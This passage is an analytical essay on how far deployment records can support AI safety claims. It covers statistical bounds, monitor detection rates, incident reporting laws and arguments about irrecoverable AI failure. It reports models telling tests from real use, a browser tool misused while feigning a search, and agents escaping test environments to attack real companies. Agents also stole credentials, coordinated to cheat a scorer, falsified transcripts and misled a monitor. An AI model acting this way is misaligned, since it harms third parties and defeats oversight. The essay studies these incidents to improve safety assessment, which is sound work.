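A model cannot shut down a power station while it is only helping someone draft a birthday invitation. Suppose that the model has the means to do the harm in one session in 100,000, for example because it has access to industrial controls. Then only 10,000 of the billion sessions are evidence for the claim. If there were no failures in those sessions, the upper bound on the failure rate is three in 10,000 such sessions.

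This bound becomes important when customers give the model more access. If one session in 100 includes the dangerous access next year, a billion sessions will contain ten million with that access. The old record would be consistent with up to 3,000 failures among them.

An assessor should apply the relevance discount first and then look for groups among the remaining sessions. If the 10,000 relevant sessions came from 10,000 unconnected customers, they may count almost in full. If they came from 20 customers with 500 sessions each, and the correlation is 0.1, they count as about 200, and the upper bound rises to 1.5 per cent.

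No amount of ordinary use can fill this gap. A model that has never had permission to move money has no record of handling that permission, and a new tool can make new kinds of failure possible. Williams and colleagues describe one, which they call "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. A model without a browser could not have done this. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that the capabilities of frontier systems also depend on how people prompt them and which tools they connect, and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature.

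The average failure rate is almost irrelevant when attackers choose the inputs. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways each, without trying to trick the model that would answer. Some rewordings changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the open model Phi-4 had an estimated five in a trillion chance of giving a harmful answer, but the chance was 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst rewording. An attacker who found that wording would need about 670 attempts on average, which a simple program can make. That wording could easily never come up in a billion sessions with people who weren't looking for it.

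### Behaviour that depends on the stakes

Relevant exposures are hardest to identify if the model treats some sessions differently. Suppose a model behaves well in ordinary use but would cause harm if it judged the stakes high enough, or the chance of detection low enough. The relevant exposures are then the sessions in which it makes that judgement, and the developer may not know which ones they are, or whether there have been any.

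More ordinary exposure adds no evidence in this case. A safe model and one waiting for a better opportunity are equally likely to produce a clean record in ordinary sessions, so by Bayes' rule the record leaves their relative odds unchanged. An assessor who thought before release that there was a 5 per cent chance the model was waiting should still think so after a billion clean sessions.

That conclusion assumes the model never mistakes an ordinary session for its opportunity. A model that made this mistake once in a million sessions would cause harm about 1,000 times in a billion sessions. If people would notice such harm, a clean record over that many sessions makes a model with this error rate very unlikely, but it is little evidence against a model that acts only when the opportunity is unmistakable.

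Williams and colleagues provide some evidence on whether models can distinguish tests from real use. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work as one or the other. It classified at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from each type of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how people were overseeing it in 62 to 76 per cent of cases in tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, and in 0.12 per cent of real conversations.

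These results show that a model could behave differently in tests if it were inclined to, though they don't show that GPT-5.2 was hiding anything. Much of the difference came from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The possibility of different behaviour in tests is one reason to value a record of real use, but high-stakes opportunities are rare in real use. To learn about this kind of model, developers need situations that look to the model like real opportunities but in which it can do no damage, or evidence that doesn't depend on its behaviour, such as an understanding of how it works internally.

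### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A session normally yields one answer, which is either harmful or not. Some researchers try to get more information from each exposure by also estimating how close the model came to a harmful answer.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour each time it is asked. Most queries have a tiny elicitation probability. The danger at large scale comes mainly from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers forecast how the maximum grows with the number of queries.

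The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extends it to larger numbers of queries.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability *p* of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −log *p* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 100,000 will have a probability of about one in 60, and the worst in a million about one in 15. A developer could forecast this without having observed any harmful answers.

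In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 queries seeking instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two of Anthropic's Claude models and their versions before fine-tuning. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

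The average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some errors were much larger than a factor of ten. To save computation, the main experiment measured the chance that the model would produce one exact harmful sentence, rather than any useful instructions. A smaller experiment, which checked for a key word anywhere in Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer, also gave fairly accurate forecasts.

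The method assumes that the test queries and the later queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study new kinds of use or attackers who adapt to the model. Their largest extrapolation was by a factor of 1,000, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a factor of a million. They expect the line to continue, but nobody has checked it over that range.

Angell and colleagues later developed a way to estimate the underlying probabilities with fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration by weighting each answer. A harmful answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give as the original counts as one-thousandth of a harmful answer. With 500 samples they can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, while plain sampling needs 10 to 20 times as many.

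They also used estimates from 30 per cent of their reworded requests to accurately predict the worst case among the other 70 per cent. But they divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the second group closely resembled requests in the first, and real deployment would be a harder test. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only small models answering single questions.

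*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviours in stages, using only the model's answers. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, and one in ten of those produces a much longer one, the much longer answers have a probability of one in 100. Further stages can reach rarer events. The researchers applied this method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 queries. They studied extremely long answers in all 12 models and endless repetition in the ten open ones. They warn against reading the results as rates in real use, because the prompts came from a mathematical procedure, not from users.

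These techniques are still at an early stage. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods that produce realistic examples of a rare behaviour. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples answers until it finds some real examples and then trains the model on them. This baseline is little help when the behaviour is too rare to find by sampling.

### Replaying old conversations

A developer can also reuse old experience by giving a new model the same conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 deployments.

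Observing how the new model behaves in situations from the old model's record avoids assuming that the new model is no worse. Forecasts made this way were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates that OpenAI later measured in use. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, but they were better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

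The simulation's worst error was on calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but OpenAI found 35.2, about 21 times as many. This seems to have happened mainly because the simulated tools and sampling system did not match the real ones. Williams and colleagues consider this fixable but accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method for now.

Replay can also miss rare behaviours. To be confident of noticing a new type of misbehaviour, the researchers required it to appear at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, which meant a rate of about 0.003 per cent. A behaviour just below that rate could occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. And if the new model has abilities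 or tools that the old users lacked, the old conversations won't test them.

### Claims about a model and claims about a method

A billion sessions, discounted for clustering and relevance, can support the claim that a model rarely fails. But developers often want to claim that their training method produces safe models. Each model is one outcome of the method, so the number of independent exposures for that claim is the number of models.

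If a developer has trained 15 models and all of them proved safe, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance that the method produces an unsafe one is 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18 per cent. An assessor with no earlier opinion would give the next model a 94 per cent chance of being safe, by the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use for a developer's past successes. Another trillion sessions with the fifteenth model would make it more certain that this model was safe, but the number of models counted would still be 15.

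Even 15 is probably too high, because developers often build a model from its predecessor or reuse the same data and code. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, the 15 models count as about six independent ones, which would leave a bound of 39 per cent. But similarity also makes a model's record more informative about a close successor. Anthropic's continuity argument, which infers that a new model is safe because similar earlier ones showed no warning signs, depends on this. The benefit disappears when the successor differs in a way that matters, and developers usually release a new model because it can do more.

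Including other companies' models in the count would help if those models failed independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this using more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions and a hiring task. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even across companies, which suggests that the most capable models are the least independent.

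*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used the clustering formula to count independent models. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the count above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. By Kohli's measure, question difficulty explained only 7 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

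Other tasks give similar results:

- For identifying software packages that use cryptography, *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models were worth about 1.6 independent ones.
- For outlining structures in medical images, groups of four models were worth between 1.6 and 2.9 in *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026).
- For questions about Colombian law, models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.
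- For forecasting events, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. For human forecasters the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3.

All these studies measure ordinary mistakes, which are common enough to compare. Dangerous behaviour could be more or less correlated across models than these mistakes are. But anyone who counts ten companies' clean records as ten independent successes has to explain why the companies' models would differ more in dangerous behaviour than in ordinary mistakes.

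### Models that learn in use

The count so far assumes that a model's weights stay fixed between releases. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers systems that would update their weights from conversations with users. In its example, a coding assistant refuses dangerous requests in testing. Users then push back, often for legitimate reasons, and over thousands of conversations the assistant learns to refuse less. According to the article, commercial pressure for such systems is likely to be strong, but frontier models did not yet learn this way at scale as of January 2026, when it was published.

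A system like this would start a new record with each update. If it updated every week, a billion sessions over 50 weeks would give each version only 20 million. How much the earlier weeks counted would depend on how confident an assessor was that no update had made the system less safe. An assessor who was 99 per cent confident about each update, and treated the updates as independent, would be only 61 per cent confident about all 50. The sessions would also be less independent, because bad behaviour learned from a few users would reach everyone at the next update.

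A chat assistant that remembers a user's earlier conversations is a milder case. Its weights don't change, so its record still describes the same model. But one conversation can influence the next, so an assessor should treat all of one user's sessions as a group. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a learning system may drift from the version evaluators tested, and re-evaluating it whenever it passes the limit. An assessor could use the same limit to decide when to stop adding new sessions to the old count, if researchers can find a measure of drift that tracks safety.

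## Whether warning events in AI systems are seen in time

A billion sessions without a reported failure are evidence of a low failure rate only if somebody would have noticed the failures. Nobody overlooks an airliner crash, but an AI model can break into a company's computers without the company or the model's developer noticing. This happened several times in 2026.

### What counts as an AI precursor

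Suppose the serious accident is an AI agent disabling a hospital's computers. Its precursors would include an agent getting into any real system without permission, leaving its closed test environment, or altering the logs people use to check on it. An agent that only gives a wrong answer has failed, but it is no closer to causing that accident.

Developers don't share a definition of a warning event. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary scheme for disclosing such events, along with six reports of its own. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI counts any behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. This definition is broad. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that answered a question about the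 sizes of lakes, then uploaded its own file to the internet so that it had a source to cite. Another model searched for exposed access keys and used them without authorisation. Both fit the definition, but the second is much closer to a serious accident.

A useful definition therefore also needs a scale of severity. The NRC can score near misses because it has a computer model of each nuclear plant, but nobody has a comparable model of an AI system and its surroundings. The nearest equivalent is resampling, in which researchers run an AI model many times from a chosen point in a real transcript and count how often it goes on to do harm. This measures what the model would do next, but not whether other safeguards would have stopped it.

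### The detection discount

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each independent exposure, and people detect each failure with probability *d*. The chance of a detected failure on one exposure is *pd*, so the chance of detecting none in *n* exposures is (1 − *pd*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05, as in the rule of three, gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/(*n*·*d*). If a monitor catches one failure in 100, a million tasks with no detected failures give the same bound as 10,000 tasks on which every failure would be detected. If *d* might be zero, a record with no detected failures supports no upper bound on *p*.

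An assessor can estimate *d* by planting known failures among ordinary transcripts and counting how many the monitor catches. If the monitor caught all of 59 planted failures, that would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that *d* is at least 0.95 for failures like those.

Anthropic tested whether one of its offline monitors, which review transcripts after the event, would have caught three incidents that it had already found. The monitor would have caught two. The best estimate of *d* is then two-thirds, but so small a sample is also consistent with a value as low as 0.14. A million clean tasks would support a bound of 4.5 failures per million if *d* is two-thirds and about 22 per million if it is 0.14. The sample probably makes the monitor look better than it is, because Anthropic had used AI agents to find the incidents, and any incident that such a search tends to overlook is missing.

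The incident that the monitor missed involved the model Claude Mythos 5. In its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions with this reasoning included, and about half when Anthropic showed it only the instructions, actions and results.

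This is a common-cause failure, because the same reasoning accompanied the harm and defeated the check on it. A single average value of *d* can therefore mislead. If a monitor catches almost every careless mistake but only one in 100 failures of this kind, a million clean tasks put the upper bound on the rate of careless mistakes at about three per million, but the bound for the other kind is 300 per million.

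### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how a search of old test transcripts uncovered the incidents. All occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a made-up network and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment, built by an outside partner called Irregular, open to the internet.

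In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model compromised a third company's application, but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

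Anthropic began its search on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. It reviewed 141,006 runs and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so the incidents had gone unseen for up to about three months. None of the three organisations had detected the intrusions. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but Anthropic did not learn about the incident from the removal.

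The search had also missed some transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident that had gone unseen for about seven months. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system, collected credentials and read one person's personal information.

Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, most of them unrelated to the faulty environment. A first pass selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is fairly good evidence that there are not many more undetected break-ins of this kind, but the first pass would miss any failure that left no sign of internet access.

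The January incident was a clear precursor, because the model reached the outside world by the same open route that the research model used later. If Anthropic had noticed the incident in January, it could have closed that route months before the later one, much as B&W could have warned Three Mile Island's operators after Davis-Besse.

### Why one run in 23,500 is the wrong rate

The three incidents found in July involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six runs repeated one exercise and attacked the same company, so together they provide little more evidence than one run would. The ratio is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often Claude attacks real systems during tests.

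Deciding which runs belong in the denominator is a bigger problem. All the incidents happened in one partner's environments, and in a properly sealed environment a model could not have carried out an attack of this kind without first breaking out. The seven runs in the four incidents are about one in 69 million of the transcripts in the larger scan, so using that scan as the denominator lowers the apparent rate almost 3,000-fold without any change in how any model behaves.

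Harm was common once a model was in the wrong situation. When Anthropic resampled Mythos 5 from the point where it had committed to its plan, the model went ahead about 77 per cent of the time. In a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. Anthropic thinks this rate is probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the automated auditor running the simulation tries to draw out bad behaviour.

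A forecast needs separate estimates of how often the dangerous situation arises and how often the model misbehaves in it. Anthropic has a rough estimate of how often the model misbehaves but says it doesn't know how often the situation arises. The figure of one in 23,500 is the product of the two rates during a period when one vendor had misconfigured its equipment, so it can't be applied to any other period.

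### How the diagnosis changed

In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It argued that the models had reasonably mistaken real systems for simulated ones because they had been told they were offline.

This account was weakened on 4 August, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in AISI's own tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes, so a misconfigured connection could not explain these actions.

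After examining its own incidents more closely, Anthropic concluded in September that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that their targets were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

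Anthropic also had to revise its most encouraging finding. In July it had pointed out that its newest model stopped by itself after realising that a target was real. When the model was resampled from that same moment, it stopped only about 5 per cent of the time. The apparent progress was mostly luck, and nobody could have discovered this from a log of the single incident.

The correct diagnosis matters because it determines the repair. Sealing the environment would have prevented the four incidents but left the models' behaviour unchanged. Anthropic never found a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it concluded that it had been wrong to omit from Mythos 5's training some exercises that reward a model for giving up when it meets a legitimate obstacle.

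### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had shared an unsanctioned message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it in five days. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat the automated scorer. From 11 July about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

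Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. The messages had been accumulating on OpenAI's systems since 8 July, so the evidence was there for 12 days before anyone at OpenAI linked the agents to the attack.

There had been earlier signs too. OpenAI set the investigators' study period to start on 26 June to cover precursor activity. Some related incidents in training happened before that date and were out of scope.

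| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR |
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | OpenAI disclosed its own incident |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | From 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | Hugging Face disclosed a breach |

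The agents also researched how to alter their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. An aircraft cannot edit its flight recorder, but for AI agents *d* may depend on the agents themselves, and it could fall in exactly the cases where they have something to hide.

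### How people find out

Only automated monitoring can cover everything a model does. Before the summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling limits detection, since a developer that reviews one transcript in ten can catch at most about a tenth of the failures confined to a single transcript. Anthropic has since added a monitor that blocks an agent's escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a human. It reports that this monitor reliably catches the behaviour in its four incidents, though it built the monitor with those incidents in mind.

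Even when a system detects a warning event, people have to believe the warning. When Anthropic's automated system flagged flawed training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use. Staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant made a similar mistake when they kept changing the clogged filters.

Reports from users and victims take little effort for the developer to collect, but they depend on those people noticing that something went wrong. Hugging Face noticed, but the three organisations that Claude broke into did not. Users are even less likely to notice a quiet failure. The person who asked about lakes received an answer with a source attached and had no obvious reason to complain.

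A retrospective search can find warning events that everyone missed at the time, if the developer kept the transcripts and knows what to look for, but it is expensive. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that almost no other developer could have run a search on that scale. Even so, Anthropic did not find an incident from January until August.

Warning events reach public databases last. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor both rely heavily on news reports, so they are useful for studying harms that became public. They can't include an event that the developer has not discovered, and a rise in their counts may only mean that journalists are paying more attention.

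Developers don't always publish what they know. OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and used other sites, but OpenAI disclosed this only after Reuters reported it, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. One of the six events OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 had happened in October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI has called its earlier disclosures ad hoc and less frequent than ideal. It now aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but it has set no deadline for complex ones, which are likely to include the most serious.

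### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents. A voluntary EU code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting under the AI Act.

| Law | What developers must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (in force since January 2026) | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from theft of its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger |
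| New York (from January 2027) | A similar list | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU | Incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; under the code, from 2 days for critical infrastructure and 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches to 15 for some other harms |

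As The Next Web points out, these duties begin only when a company knows about an incident. Under a law with a 15-day deadline, Anthropic's January incident could legally have gone unreported until late August or September. The deadlines also give a company no reason to look harder for incidents, and arguably a small reason not to.

Most of the 2026 incidents probably fall outside the California list. Nobody died or was injured. The clause on deception excludes tests designed to elicit it, and Anthropic says Claude never tried to conceal its actions. The Hugging Face incident comes closer to meeting that clause, because OpenAI had not designed its test to make agents falsify transcripts, but a regulator would still have to decide that the falsification showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU code fits these incidents better because its category for cybersecurity breaches includes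 cyberattacks involving a model.

The American laws are therefore mainly accident-reporting laws, with one narrow clause for precursors. OpenAI has asked Congress for a broader duty to give prompt written notice whenever a model circumvents security controls. That duty would have covered the Hugging Face incident, but perhaps not Anthropic's, because Claude used a connection that somebody had left open.

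### What a working precursor system would add

Aviation and nuclear power use shared definitions, protect people who report events, and have organisations that analyse events from across each industry. AI has only partial versions of all three.

OpenAI says there is no industry-wide standard for which incidents developers should disclose, and it hopes its framework will be a first step. For now, the public counts are not comparable. OpenAI warns that its six reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs. In one of them it mentions 27 cases of a model editing the summaries it used to continue its work, but readers cannot calculate a rate without knowing how many opportunities the model had to do so.

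Protection for people who report incidents is uneven. Any OpenAI employee may flag an incident, but OpenAI decides what to publish. California protects certain employees of AI developers who report catastrophic dangers. Neither arrangement resembles the aviation scheme, in which NASA collects the reports and cannot punish anyone. Companies that disclose their own near misses get bad publicity and no protection. Wijk and colleagues were worried about this. They write that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

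No organisation has the task of analysing every developer's events. METR comes closest, and it works on whatever terms each company offers:

- At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues spent six days on the premises and had about 1,300 transcripts, so many that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information.
- For its four incidents, Anthropic agreed to an eight-week investigation, with the option of an extension, and allowed its employees to share confidential information.
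- For one section of Anthropic's August risk report, METR wrote a lighter review from that document alone. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR would want to know whether an agent would have behaved even worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes address the real cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

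An organisation that saw every developer's events could also spot causes common to several events. The Next Web reported over the summer that breaches at three laboratories involved the same vendor, a link that no developer could have discovered from its own transcripts alone.

### Plentiful warnings or lucky finds

An optimist can argue that people learned a lot from these incidents and that the harm was limited. The incidents gave warning of misbehaviour this severe, which Anthropic's testing before release had not. They also exposed a faulty vendor environment, a monitor that a model's own reasoning could mislead, and a mistake in training. In the simulated exercise where Mythos 5 did serious harm in 82 per cent of runs, the two newer models that Anthropic tested did so in 31 and 33 per cent. News of the problem also spread quickly. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's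 disclosure, whereas B&W failed to pass on a clear warning in 13 months.

The improvement is less certain than it appears from those percentages. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real internet.

A pessimist would argue that each discovery depended on the one before it. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, OpenAI might have traced it much later, and Anthropic would have had no disclosure to respond to. If Anthropic had not been collecting transcripts for METR, it might never have found the January incident. The models also made detection easier, because Claude wrote down what it was doing and OpenAI's agents discussed their plans on a board that investigators could read. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence,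 called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one people get.

The pessimist has the stronger case for 2026. There were many precursors, but people found the most informative ones late and partly by accident, and a safety claim cannot depend on that happening again. Monitoring has since improved, and an assessor can give credit for this by treating the periods differently. Runs under a monitor with a measured detection rate count in proportion to that rate. Earlier runs count only to the extent that a later search would have found a failure in them, and a search can easily leave out the transcripts that matter, as the July search of 141,006 runs shows.

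## Whether an AI failure leaves room to learn from it

After the incidents of 2026, developers could still stop their agents, read the transcripts and change the training. Learning from use works only if people can still do such things after a failure. People were arguing about how far to rely on learning from use for chemicals and nuclear power long before the question came up for AI.

### Trial and error, and its limits

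The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies become safer by trying things, making mistakes and recovering from them. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter dated four days after the accident at Three Mile Island began, he rejected the demand that nobody try a technology until it is guaranteed against error. He wrote that the first models of anything are rarely reliable and that people find the faults by using them, so fewer trials leave more faults uncorrected.

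He also thought that trying to prevent every conceivable accident makes people less able to cope with unforeseen ones. It uses up resources and favours large organisations that adopt one solution everywhere, so a wrong solution does widespread damage. He preferred resilience, the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur. For energy, this meant having several sources, so that trouble with one would leave the others available.

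Wildavsky developed the argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). According to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky would rely mainly on preventing harm in advance only when people can predict what will go wrong and know what to do about it. Otherwise, he would rely more on resilience. He thought a whole system stays stable because its parts take risks and some of them fail.

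He did set limits. In the 1979 letter, he accepts guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils, and says he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy supply. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) says that if the slightest error could spread and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. This advice conflicts with the later rule when a hazard is both poorly understood and irrecoverable, which is how the most worried people see advanced AI.

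*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) explains why trial and error can fail. A single trial may put billions of people at risk, and the damage may be irreversible. Evidence of an error can also arrive too late. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT, for example, took about 25 years to accumulate. And there may be too many hazards to watch, as with the 60,000 chemicals then in commercial use in the United States.

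Yet when Morone and Woodhouse studied how the country had regulated five kinds of hazard, they found that learning from error had worked better than they expected. Soon after the 1870s, for example, beekeepers noticed that new pesticides were killing their bees, simple tests confirmed it, and orchardists began waiting until the blossom had gone before they sprayed. Morone and Woodhouse attribute part of this success to an ecosystem that had so far been more forgiving than anyone could reasonably have expected. They recommend learning from experience as a supplement, once protections against the worst outcomes are in place.

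Their best example is early genetic engineering. In the mid-1970s scientists worked under strict containment, tested worst-case scenarios in the laboratory, and relaxed the rules as reassuring results came in. This was possible because they could simulate the worst case safely, which nobody could do for damage to the ozone layer.

### The argument that AI allows only one attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the worst case for AI is also impossible to test. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he wrote that people who get superhuman AI wrong on the first try will not learn from the mistake, because they will be dead. He and Nate Soares developed the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and an online supplement. Readers quote the supplement at length in the discussion of *A non-review of "If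 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

They divide AI development into two periods. In the earlier one, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist people who try to change its goals, so researchers can experiment, fail and try again. In the later one, an AI or group of AIs would succeed if it tried to kill everyone. Alignment methods are meant to give an AI the goals people intend. Researchers have to develop these methods in the earlier period, but the methods have to work in the later one, when a failure leaves nobody to correct them.

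Yudkowsky and Soares think the change between the periods is likely to matter because it alters what the AI can gain by misbehaving. They compare it to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be safe as dictator of a country. People in the town are watching him and can throw him out, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence about what he would do with an army.

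Researchers could try to make a weak AI believe it had a real opportunity to win. But they would need a theory of how its thinking in the simulation relates to the thinking of a much more capable successor, and nobody could test that theory until the successor existed. Gradual progress doesn't remove this difficulty, because at some point an AI will be able to win for the first time.

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2026 post *Irretrievability*, his defenders say the issue is whether people will learn enough beforehand. They complain that critics keep responding to the claim that experiments are useless, which the argument doesn't make.

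Yudkowsky's post *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence) uses the example of Mars Observer, a NASA probe that cost $813 million. NASA lost contact with the probe after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers had plenty of experience with spacecraft, but not with that valve after 11 months in space, and they could not reach the probe to repair it.

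The example shows that relevant experience can still miss a fatal fault. It illustrates irrecoverable loss less well, because NASA survived and later put other probes into orbit around Mars. Yudkowsky's conclusion follows only if an AI failure would destroy humanity's ability to try again.

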